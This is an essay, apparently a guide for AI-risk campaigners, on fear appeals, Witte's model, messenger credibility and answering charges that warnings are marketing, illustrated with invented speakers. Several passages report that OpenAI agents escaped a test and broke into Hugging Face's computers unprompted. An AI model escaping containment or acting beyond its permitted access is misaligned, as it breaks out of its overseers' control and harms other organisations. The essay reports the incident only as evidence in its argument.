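"I worry about what chatbots do to children too, though it isn't the main reason I campaign. When a chatbot gives a lonely teenager dreadful advice, I doubt anyone at the company wanted it to. Companies train these systems instead of writing out every rule, so they can't be sure how one will behave until people are using it. In July some of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test and broke into another company's computers, and nobody had told them to. The companies are now trying to build something much smarter than any of us, and they still don't know how to make sure it does what they want. If nobody reins them in, I think there's about a one-in-seven chance that within twenty years it kills us all or takes control from us for good. What happens to a teenager with a chatbot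 doesn't prove that, and you can want chatbots tested without agreeing with me about the rest. Requiring companies to test their systems before release and let outsiders check the results would help with both dangers, though I don't think it would be enough for the second."

Ruth says early on that chatbots aren't her main concern, so nobody can later accuse her of hiding it. She explains what she thinks the two dangers have in common, which is that the makers can't reliably predict or control what they have trained. She uses the Hugging Face attack as a step between the two because it involved more capable systems than a homework chatbot, and she doesn't claim it hurt anyone. Her request would help the parents even if she is wrong about extinction.

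A speaker could ruin her warning by saying that AI is already killing our children and will soon kill the rest of us. The line is catchy, but it treats a child's suicide, which usually has many causes, as the first death in a war with machines. A parent in the audience who has lost a child would have good reason to walk out.

A sharp parent might challenge this link in another way. He could say that companies design chatbots to keep people talking, so one that draws a child away from his family is working as intended, and the trouble is greed. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves complain of chatbots that companies have optimised for engagement. Ruth should admit that he may be right about many of these cases, and that they are then better evidence of the companies' priorities than of whether anyone can control a superintelligence. She would still have the other half of her argument, because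 OpenAI had nothing to gain from its agents breaking into Hugging Face.

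## Pairing fear with something people can do

Ruth ended her speech to the parents by asking that companies test their systems and let outsiders check the results. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether a fear appeal, a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat, needs an ending like that. Most of their evidence is about smoking, cancer and tetanus, where a listener can protect herself, for example by getting vaccinated, but she can't do anything comparable to protect herself from superintelligence.

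### Witte's model

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified three defensive reactions to alarming messages, which *Appeal to fear in health care* lists as inattention, aggression towards the speaker and avoidance of the subject. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the Extended Parallel Process Model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) to explain when people react defensively and when they do as the message recommends.

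According to Witte, a listener first judges the threat by how bad the outcome would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to her (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, she ignores the message. Otherwise she then judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether she can carry it out (self-efficacy).

*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two ways people respond to a threat that frightens them. People who think they can avert the danger start planning how, which Witte calls danger control. In the paper's example, someone at risk of skin cancer decides to wear sunscreen at the beach. If she thinks she can't avert the danger, she turns to fear control and manages the feeling instead, by refusing to think about cancer, denying the risk or deciding that someone is manipulating her. People switch from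 danger control to fear control at a "critical point", where the threat they perceive begins to outweigh the efficacy they perceive. Making a message scarier helps until that point, after which it makes things worse.

After the Chernobyl disaster, European governments assured people that their own reactors were safe. A poll near two French nuclear power stations found that only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened. Witte concludes that the governments had talked about the threat when people were asking what could protect them from it. The opposite problem arose in 1988, when American health officials urged 80 million households to test for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded because they didn't think the gas would hurt them.

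Witte's account of people who live next to a reactor fits AI less well. She suggests that they may control their fear by denying that an accident could happen, ignoring the reactor or protesting angrily. But enough protesters can get a reactor closed, so protest may be their most sensible way to control the danger. The theory was designed for precautions that individuals can take, such as using sunscreen or condoms, and is harder to apply to a threat that people can reduce only by acting together.

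### Two listeners on Witte's scale

In 1996 Witte and three colleagues published the Risk Behavior Diagnosis Scale, a questionnaire to find out which side of the critical point a person is on. People rate how far they agree with twelve statements, three for each of the two parts of threat and the two parts of efficacy. The researcher then subtracts the total threat score from the total efficacy score. A positive result suggests danger control, so the person should hear about both the threat and the remedy. A negative result suggests fear control, and the person should hear only about the remedy.

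Suppose Ruth asks people to email their MP in support of compulsory safety tests, and two of them answer the questionnaire on a scale of 1 to 5. Dana came to the parents' meeting and has slept badly since. Marek is the translator from the library. Their scores are invented.

| | Dana | Marek |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 15 | 12 |
| Susceptibility | 13 | 4 |
| **Threat** | **28** | **16** |
| Response efficacy | 5 | 8 |
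| Self-efficacy | 11 | 12 |
| **Efficacy** | **16** | **20** |
| **Efficacy minus threat** | **−12** | **+4** |

Dana knows how to send an email but thinks it would be pointless. Ruth should stop describing the danger to her and explain what an email can do. For example, Ruth could say that more than a hundred British parliamentarians have backed binding rules for the most powerful AI, and that hearing from constituents gives other MPs a reason to look into the issue.

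Marek scores +4 only because he hardly feels threatened, and under Witte's model such people do nothing. The score implies that he is dealing with the danger, but he took a leaflet and went to find a book. Ruth should therefore look at the threat score before she subtracts anything. Marek won't care how to email an MP until he has a reason to believe that this could happen to him.

The subtraction also arbitrarily assumes that a point of threat counts as much as a point of efficacy. Ruth can't hand out questionnaires at a stall, but she could get most of the benefit by asking people whether they think the threat could really happen and whether they think anything would help.

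### What the experiments support

The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015). It combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants, and compared people who received a more frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The more frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 61st percentile.

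Messages that told people the remedy worked, or that they could manage it, had an average effect of 0.43. Messages without such a statement had an average effect of 0.21. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire". So the data support Witte's advice to include a remedy, but not the prediction that people will generally reject a warning that lacks one.

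That finding is less reassuring for AI than it seems, because a message can leave out the remedy when the listener already knows it. A smoker who hears that cigarettes kill already knows that he could stop. Witte expected people to rely on their past experience in such cases, and hardly anyone has experience of preventing a superintelligence. A speaker who describes extinction without saying what listeners can do may therefore do worse than the average of 0.21 suggests, though nobody has tested this.

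The data did not show the critical point either. In the 21 samples where researchers had used at least three levels of fear, the most frightening messages did about as well as the moderate ones. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction, but a speaker who has already said AI could kill everyone has little reason to add gruesome detail. She may do better to talk about susceptibility, the listener's own risk of harm. Messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility had an average effect of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for those that stressed only severity, though the difference could be due to chance. One message told women that one in fourteen of them would develop breast cancer, and added, "You also run that risk!" Warnings about extinction usually stress severity much more than susceptibility.

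Tannenbaum and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the evidence. Researchers had not randomly assigned remedies across all these studies, so the messages that included one may have differed in other ways, such as recommending something easier. Also, only 71 of the 248 samples measured whether people felt afraid, so most of the studies can't test Witte's theory that fear itself drives people to reject a message.

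### The critics

Researchers still disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes opponents' argument that these appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok ran a stricter test, using only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour. They found only six, in which a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, much as Witte would predict.

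Six studies is very few, but the critics are right to insist on measuring behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study had measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine.

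An average of 248 samples can also hide people who react badly. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* warns that defensive reactions may be most common among those most at risk, and cites an experiment on parents by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues. In that 2014 experiment, pictures of children with vaccine-preventable diseases backfired, making parents more likely to say that vaccines cause autism.

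### A gloomy message in 63 countries

Climate change is closer to AI risk than skin cancer is, because one person can do very little about it alone. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from a literary text. Everyone then reported their beliefs, the policies they supported, and whether they would share a post about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

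A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change raised willingness to share the post by 12.1%, more than any other message, but people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. It also reduced support for climate policies among people who were initially sceptical or unsure.

The researchers suggest that the gloomy message may have made planting a tree seem futile, which would fit Witte's model. They also suggest that participants may have run out of patience, because the messages that reduced tree planting took the longest to get through. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time. These results don't test Witte's model directly, since nobody compared the gloomy message with the same message plus a remedy.

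For someone warning about AI, the result on sceptics may matter more than the tree-planting result. Participants' average belief in climate change was 85.7 out of 100, so the doubters were a minority. Far fewer people think AI is likely to cause human extinction, so a typical audience for that warning may have more in common with the doubters. But sharing matters more to a campaign that is still trying to get attention.

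A message about successful collective action did better on policy, increasing support for climate measures among people who already mostly believed in the problem, although it didn't get them to plant more trees. This suggests changing Witte's question from "Can I prevent this?" to "Can enough of us prevent this, and would I be of any use?" Dana could honestly answer yes to the new question, even though she knows her own email won't save her.

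Making people feel personally guilty looks less promising. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a more recent comparison of climate messages, found that people didn't change their behaviour after being told their carbon footprint. The volunteer who scolded Marek for using ChatGPT tried something similar, and it didn't work on him.

### What to ask for

A request should fit what the listener can do. The examples below assume that Ruth wants mandatory testing and a way to shut down dangerous systems.

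| Listener | Too vague | Specific | What Ruth can honestly claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | "Demand safe AI" | "Email your MP this week and ask them to support outside testing before release" | One email will probably change nothing, but a few dozen might get her a meeting |
| Official | "Take this seriously" | "Ask the minister in writing who could order a dangerous AI system to be shut down" | The minister will have to answer, or admit that nobody knows |
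| Engineer | "Think about what you're building" | "Before the next test, write down which result would make you oppose the release, and show your manager" | It makes a bad result harder to explain away, but the company can still ignore it |

The best-known evidence for being specific comes from an experiment that Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones published in 1965. They gave students at Yale frightening information about tetanus and urged them to get a free vaccination. About 3% of the students who received only this message went, compared with about 28% of those who also got a campus map showing the health centre and a prompt to plan when they would go. None of the students who got the map and prompt without the frightening information went, so both parts seem to have been necessary. These percentages come from very small groups, though, and represent fewer than ten vaccinated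 students.

In the larger collection of studies, Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear difference between messages that recommended one specific thing and those that gave several general recommendations. But fear appeals worked about twice as well for something people do once (an effect size of 0.43) as for something they must keep doing (0.21). "Email your MP this week" is closer to a one-time action than "get involved in AI policy".

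People may agree to a specific request without fearing extinction, since participants in the Engagious focus groups backed safeguards such as a kill switch whether or not they expected a catastrophe. Getting people to act on such opinions is harder. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, few of the people who said they would sign a petition did so. Ruth might therefore achieve more with many listeners by helping them write the email on the spot than by spending another five minutes on the danger.

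Others use Witte's model to keep people from worrying about superintelligence at all. In *Public Sensemaking of Risk and Threat*, a training video for farm advisers, Alex Kirkpatrick of Washington State University recommends pairing the threat of losing a job to AI with a course that could help people keep it. This fits the model well because taking the course may protect a person's income. For superintelligence, Kirkpatrick advises acknowledging the fear as valid, stressing that nothing of the kind exists yet, and leaving out efficacy because the adviser doesn't want anyone to act.

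Kirkpatrick sincerely believes other risks are more pressing, and an adviser who agrees can say so. But the video moves from "extremely low probability" to "zero susceptibility", which is a different claim. Ruth would call both claims wrong, and Witte's model can't be used to determine who is right.

### Fatalism and distress

Some listeners believe the warning and conclude that nothing can be done. PauseAI tells its members that "fatalism is comfortable", because people without hope don't have to work for a better outcome. That may be true of some people, but others have noticed how much money is behind AI and how badly governments cooperate. Ruth can't tell the two groups apart by looking, so she should treat "it's inevitable" as a claim and answer it.

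PauseAI answers that countries have already banned ozone-destroying chemicals and laser weapons designed to blind people, and that only a few companies can make the chips that advanced AI requires. The two bans are weaker precedents than they look, because manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals and few armies depended on blinding lasers, whereas AI companies expect to earn fortunes. The point about chips is better because it concerns AI itself and gives governments somewhere to start. Ruth can say that stopping the race would be hard and might fail, without calling it impossible.

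Dana's problem is distress, and the meta-analysis is no reassurance about that. In it, a message counted as a success if it moved attitudes, intentions or behaviour in the right direction, so a message that led a woman to email her MP and then lie awake for a month would count. Ruth should also consider the distress a message causes.

Ruth can start by telling Dana that her own estimate also implies an 85% chance of no catastrophe within twenty years, even if nobody reins in the companies, and better odds if somebody does. That is still frightening, but Dana may have gone home believing her children were certain to die. Ruth can then suggest sending one email and tell Dana she has no duty to do more.

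PauseAI's advice would be wrong for Dana. The group tells supporters that "there are no adults in the room right now" and that they must take responsibility themselves. That might rouse a complacent executive, but it gives a frightened mother a job she can't do. If she can't function for weeks, she needs a doctor more than a campaign. If she talks about harming herself, Ruth should stop talking about AI and help her get urgent support.

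### Offering an action that won't work

Witte's model is about perceived efficacy, so even a useless remedy can calm people and win their cooperation. In the early 1950s, American schoolchildren watched *Duck and Cover*, a film in which a cartoon turtle taught them to shelter from an atomic bomb. Ducking could protect a child some miles from the explosion against flying glass, but it would have done nothing for a child close to it. In *The Imaginary War* (1994), the historian Guy Oakes argued that civil defence was largely an attempt to manage the public's fear so that Americans would keep supporting a policy that risked nuclear war.

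Campaigners against AI risk face a smaller version of the same temptation. Ruth could quickly raise Dana's score by telling her that a petition will keep her children safe. She could also circulate a petition she expects no minister to read, just to collect email addresses. Both would count as manipulation under the test, because she wouldn't want the people who signed to know what she thought. The second would be fine if the form said, "This probably won't change the minister's mind, but it lets us contact you when there's a vote."

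A speaker can honestly suggest an action even if it isn't likely to succeed. People vote and give blood without expecting their own contribution to be decisive. Ruth only has to believe that the action will help a little or might help a lot, and say so. She can even suggest something mainly because it will make Dana feel less helpless, as long as she gives that as the reason.

A speaker who thinks that emails and safety tests are worthless should ask for what he thinks would work, such as an international ban, and admit how far away it is. If he can't think of anything that would help, he can still tell people what he believes when they ask. Witte's model predicts that many of them will respond by changing the subject, but inventing a remedy to prevent that would be dishonest.

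## Who should deliver the warning, and how to answer doubts about motive

A listener may reject an honest warning because of who gives it. Marek might have listened differently to another translator, or to an engineer who had built the software that cut his pay.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

Psychologists divide a speaker's credibility into expertise (whether she is in a position to know the truth) and trustworthiness (whether she is willing to tell it). In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. For example, an article on whether anyone could build a nuclear submarine was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's position when the source was credible, compared with 7% when it wasn't. Four weeks later the gap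 had closed, apparently because students no longer connected the arguments with their sources.

A speaker with a terrible reputation can still persuade people by arguing against his own interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed this in 1966 using a mock interview with a convicted criminal, Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano. He persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that the courts should have less power, but he did at least as well as a prosecutor when both argued for more. Readers could see no reason for him to say this unless he believed it.

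AI executives who warn about their own products look a little like Napolitano, but only to listeners who think the warning hurts the company. It is obvious what a criminal wants from the courts, but people disagree about whether an executive gains or loses by saying his product could end the world.

In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two biases that listeners may suspect in a speaker. Reporting bias means that she knows the truth but won't say it, and knowledge bias means that her background has given her a distorted picture. A researcher who gives up a fortune to warn about AI answers the suspicion of reporting bias but not of knowledge bias, since she may have spent years among colleagues who all believe the same thing.

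### Comparing the speakers

| Speaker | What they can speak about with authority | What a sceptic may say |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist outside the companies | How the technology works and what nobody understands about it | "You've never seen the newest systems", or "You need grants" |
| Company leader | The company's plans and its most advanced systems | "You're advertising" |
| Former employee | What colleagues said and did | "You have a grudge", or "You still own shares" |
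| Security official | How states and criminals would use AI, and how governments plan for disasters | "You always see threats" |
| Priest or other religious leader | What people owe each other, and what they should never gamble with | "You know nothing about computers" |
| Parent | What AI has done to their own child | "That isn't extinction" |

Polls favour the scientists, though few of them cover warnings. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54% of Americans trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, compared with 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot", and 34% didn't trust them at all. The 13% leaves out people who answered "some", so it can't be compared directly with the scientists' 54%. But people who used AI several times a day preferred an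 AI chief executive's judgement to that of Congress, by 44% to 34%.

A poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, addressed the question more directly. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the sources Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. Adults who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers.

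Public trust in scientists varies with the scientist's field and the listener's political party. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that, in Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys between 2023 and 2025, Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they feared that AI research was having unintended consequences. An AI scientist who warns of disaster therefore confirms what some people already dislike about her profession. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and found that AI itself was not a polarised issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

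None of this shows who would be most persuasive. That would take an experiment in which people read the same warning about AI under different names, as Hovland and Weiss's students did, and such published experiments are very hard to find. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner or a *WIRED* journalist. The passages also made different arguments, so a difference in readers' reactions could be due to either the text or the author. In the Engagious focus groups, company leaders' warnings got a weak response from conservatives, but nobody tested the same script with other speakers.

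Research on climate change is a partial substitute. In 2021 Matthew Goldberg and colleagues published a field experiment in which Republicans in two congressional districts saw online videos for a month from people they might trust, including a retired Air Force general and an evangelical climate scientist. Republicans' belief that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful rose by several percentage points. The videos also appealed to conservative values, so the rise can't be attributed to the speakers alone.

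A speaker can have an audience without being an authority on AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI's own YouTube videos had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million. An episode of the science show *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. These view counts are good evidence that people watched, but they don't show whether viewers believed the warning. Sponsorship also gives sceptics a reason to doubt the message, so creators should say early and clearly who paid.

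The right messenger depends partly on the claim. A bereaved mother is the best person to tell a committee what a chatbot said to her son, but she has no special knowledge of superintelligence. A campaigner who puts her forward to predict extinction is using sympathy for her to promote a claim she can't support. Clergy are in a similar position. Pope Leo XIV has spoken about what AI means for human dignity, justice and labour, subjects on which a pope has some standing. He could go further and say that nobody has the right to risk everyone's life, but a scientist would need to say how large the risk is.

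### The charge that warnings are marketing

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, has made the most careful version of the case against the speakers. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he lists five ways in which people in AI can profit from fear:

- Companies that train large models can push governments to burden their competitors, including those who release their models openly.
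- Entrepreneurs can attract investors, since a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot.
- Frightening claims bring cheap publicity.
- A company can present its own product as the safe one, and a legislator can play the saviour.
- New rules create customers for businesses that help AI companies comply with them.

Ng explains how someone could come to exaggerate without lying. He has seen people make a mild remark about danger, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist. Having spoken publicly, they feel obliged to stay consistent. This criticism is harder to answer than an accusation of fraud, because a speaker who had changed in this way would sincerely believe the warning.

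Others have made the charge against AI companies and campaigners. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who answered evidence of harm in 1953 by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with future risks. The Canadian publication The Logic points out that two of the campaigners, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, share a major donor, Open Philanthropy, which also gave $30 million to OpenAI.

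Ng has his own reasons to dislike regulation. He invests in AI start-ups, sits on Amazon's board and describes himself as strongly in favour of open source. He also says that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that he would rather argue about what a policy will do. A speaker accused of marketing can quote that in reply, but she should address the incentives first.

### Who warned early, and what the companies lobbied for

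People were warning about intelligent machines long before anyone could sell them. Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Neither had an AI company to promote, so the idea can't have come from marketing, though marketing could still explain why some companies repeat it. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He helped found OpenAI that December, and the warning helped explain why the world needed it.

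Many of the people with the most AI to sell play down fears about it, which they would be unlikely to do if fear sold AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. However, an established company with customers needs a frightening story less than a start-up looking for investors does, so these examples don't rule out that start-ups use fear to raise money.

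The record on lobbying is mixed. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, which is close to what Ng fears. The next month *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, while Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that wanted rules to shut out small competitors should have liked the bill, since it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. This doesn't answer Ng's worry about open models, whose developers feared being held responsible for what other people did with them. Anthropic has also pressed for tighter controls on selling chips to China, which would protect Americans if the company is right about the danger and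 would hamper its Chinese competitors either way.

The charge of self-interest fits some companies on some occasions. It is weakest against people with nothing to sell, although even they usually have some interest. Yoshua Bengio works outside the companies, but according to Fortune (2025), he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, with $30 million in funding. A determined sceptic could say that the money depends on people staying worried.

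### What Jacob Coxon gave up

Economists call an act a costly signal when someone who didn't mean it would lose too much by doing it. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may be one. In Mills (2026), *Scoop*, he says that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (become his to keep). He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* recast this as a protest, saying that he didn't want to make Anthropic more valuable if he no longer believed in what it was building.

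The sacrifice is good evidence that he wasn't warning people to raise the value of Anthropic shares, but weaker evidence about his motives in general. He still owns shares in OpenAI, and anyone who believes that fear sells AI could say that his thread advertised OpenAI too. But the thread accused both companies of behaving irresponsibly. As translated in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, it also suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Such a ban would presumably hurt the value of his remaining shares.

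Coxon's sacrifice also came from leaving, and he would have made the same one if he had left for an unrelated reason and said nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, gave clearer evidence of sincerity in 2024. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him vested shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI backed down after a public outcry and he kept the shares, but he had refused before he knew that it would. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, but he was 75 and might well have retired anyway.

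A costly signal is much stronger evidence that a speaker is sincere than that his claim is true. Suppose a listener thinks a departing researcher is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. She guesses that one in five sincere people would give up their shares, compared with one in fifty insincere people. After hearing that he gave up his shares, she should raise her estimate of the chance that he is sincere from 50% to about 91%.

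Now suppose she is certain he is sincere, and that before hearing him she thought the danger had a 5% chance of being real. She thinks an honest insider would be this frightened 60% of the time if the danger is real and 40% of the time if it isn't, because people in such companies frighten each other. Her new estimate is (0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4), or about 7%. These numbers are invented, but her estimate will rise only slightly whenever an insider might easily be scared and wrong. More resignations would raise it further only if the people resigning had reached their views independently, and the same is true of signatures on employees' collective letters.

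The resignation also doesn't show that Anthropic did anything wrong. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. It would be unfair to conclude that people who keep their shares don't mean what they say. Evan Hubinger gave his own frightening estimate while still working at Anthropic.

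### Arguing from the audience's values

Speakers can also get an audience to listen by connecting a warning to what the audience already cares about, which psychologists call moral reframing. In an experiment published in 2013, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer had Americans read one of several messages about the environment. One described the harm people were doing to nature, and another stressed purity and showed pictures of filthy drinking water and a forest full of rubbish. After reading about purity, conservatives supported environmental protection about as much as liberals did.

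People rarely appeal to their audience's values without prompting. For a 2015 paper, Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and only 9% appealed to values that conservatives tend to hold more strongly, such as loyalty. Conservatives did no better when they had to persuade liberals. In the same paper, conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans.

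Readers in these experiments mostly saw a short text and gave their opinion immediately. They couldn't question the writer or check what he had told other people, so the studies don't show what happens when an audience discovers that a speaker doesn't share the values he appeals to.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, tried something similar in September 2025, when he warned about AI risks at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees. He published the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). Miller has complained elsewhere that many pro-Trump influencers portray worries about catastrophic AI as a "hoax".

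Miller introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent. He said that superintelligence could exterminate humanity and that he put the chance well above 50%. Because many people seem oddly unconcerned by this, he said, he would spend the rest of his time on what would happen if everyone survived. He argued that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate, and called for people to treat AI developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He reported getting good questions and a lot of interest from conservative media, but nobody measured whether the speech changed any minds.

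Some people who share Miller's fear of AI disliked his speech. One of them, Kaj Sotala, had expected to applaud it, but thought Miller was demonising everyone associated with building AI, including many safety researchers. He thought Miller's listeners would now discount the people who understand the problem best. Miller replied that regulation and treaties wouldn't be enough, and that moral stigma was the main power campaigners had.

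Miller's argument with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was mostly about Miller's manners. Habryka liked some of his work but thought his posts on X broke the norms of reasonable discussion too often for him to count as a member of the community in good standing. Miller answered that X is for influence and persuasion, and that he uses different styles there, on podcasts, on LessWrong and in academic papers. Habryka agreed that standards differ between places, but found him too aggressive even for X. Miller is surely right that posts on X shouldn't read like journal articles, but insults there reach the people insulted, including some of the engineers whom other campaigners are trying to persuade.

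### When each group hears a different story

Miller was candid about the order of his speech. He stated the main danger, gave his estimate and explained why he was moving on. His appeal to religion is more awkward. A reader asked whether he really opposed atheism and suggested that, if he didn't, it was manipulative to talk as though he shared the audience's fear of it. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for several decades and was now an agnostic, and that he thought atheists who worry about AI had been too dismissive of believers. He answered openly, but people at the conference who heard him say "our faith" would reasonably have taken him for a believer.

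He could have made nearly the same argument without that phrase. Suppose Ruth, who isn't religious, speaks at a church. She can say, "You believe that every person is made in the image of God. I don't, but I do think nobody has the right to gamble with all of us, and I'd like your help." She appeals to the congregation's values without claiming them as her own, and she could repeat her words at a meeting of atheists without embarrassment.

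Speakers should also ask what would satisfy an audience that accepted their argument. Miller warned that AI tutors would teach children left-wing values. A company could respond by building a conservative tutor, as one critic of the alliance more or less predicted. Parents who cared only about the tutor would then have no reason to keep worrying about superintelligence.

Tailoring a warning to different groups becomes dishonest when the versions can't all be true or the speaker's requests conflict. A campaigner could tell trade unionists that AI companies can't be relied on to pay the workers they displace, tell conservatives that permanent dependence on such payments would be degrading, and believe both. But if she promises the unionists generous payments for life and tells the conservatives she will fight those payments, she is lying to at least one group. The simplest safeguard is to write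 each speech as though the other group will hear a recording of it.

### "You are only saying this to sell your product"

The best answer depends on whether the speaker has a product. Suppose Priya, an invented safety researcher, works at an AI company and owns shares in it. Someone in the audience makes the accusation. She might reply:

"I have a reason to exaggerate. I own shares in the company, and if you go home thinking our AI is incredibly powerful, that could make me richer. I also work with people who share my worries, so I may be wrong in a way I can't see. I don't want you to rely on my word. In July another company's AI agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's computers. An outside group called METR investigated, and you can read what they found. I want a law that lets independent inspectors block a dangerous release, including one of ours, even if it means we lose the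 launch. If my company lobbies against that law, you should hold it against us."

Priya admits to both kinds of bias, offers evidence that doesn't come from her employer, and asks for something that could cost her money. She can say this only if she has checked what her company lobbies for. If it already opposes such laws, she has to say so herself. She should also expect somebody to ask why she still works there, and she needs a true answer.

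Ruth, whom nobody pays to campaign and who owns no shares in AI companies, has an easier time:

"I'm not selling a product or being paid for this, and I can show you who funds the campaign. You may be right about some of the people who build AI. I don't want them judging the safety of their own systems either, so I'm asking for outside tests. But even if every one of them is exaggerating to impress investors, does that tell you whether they can control what they're building?"

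She could have stopped after the first sentence and won the exchange, but the listener would have learned nothing about AI. She also doesn't claim to be perfectly neutral. She has spent years saying this in public and would be embarrassed to be wrong, which is the trap Ng describes. If the listener has read about donors who funded both campaigners and OpenAI, he will ask whether her donors did too, and she should find out before she puts up the stall.

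## Warning people who work at AI companies

Ruth might also want to warn Priya, the safety researcher who admitted to owning shares in her employer. The conversation would be odd, because Priya knows the technology better than Ruth does and heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction years ago. Her income, her friendships and her belief that she is doing something worthwhile all depend on the company. She may agree with most of what Ruth says and still think resigning would achieve nothing.

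Some of Priya's colleagues think the danger is nonsense. Ruth has to find out whether the insider she is talking to agrees with them, because arguing that superintelligence is dangerous wastes time with someone who already thinks so.

### What AI researchers say they believe

In early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and presented them with arguments that AI could be dangerous in the long term. Most of the researchers had submitted papers to leading conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. They disagreed about whether the arguments were valid. Those who rejected the arguments often expected ordinary development to solve the problem, or testing to catch it before release. Many assumed that somebody else was handling it.

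About half a year later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a lot for one conversation, although *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) had no comparison group and relied on the researchers' own reports. Gates suspects that being friendly, knowing the arguments and having a post at Stanford all helped. Ruth can do the first two, but she can't become a colleague. Gates also thinks established researchers have a more settled picture of the world, so changing their minds takes a dialogue.

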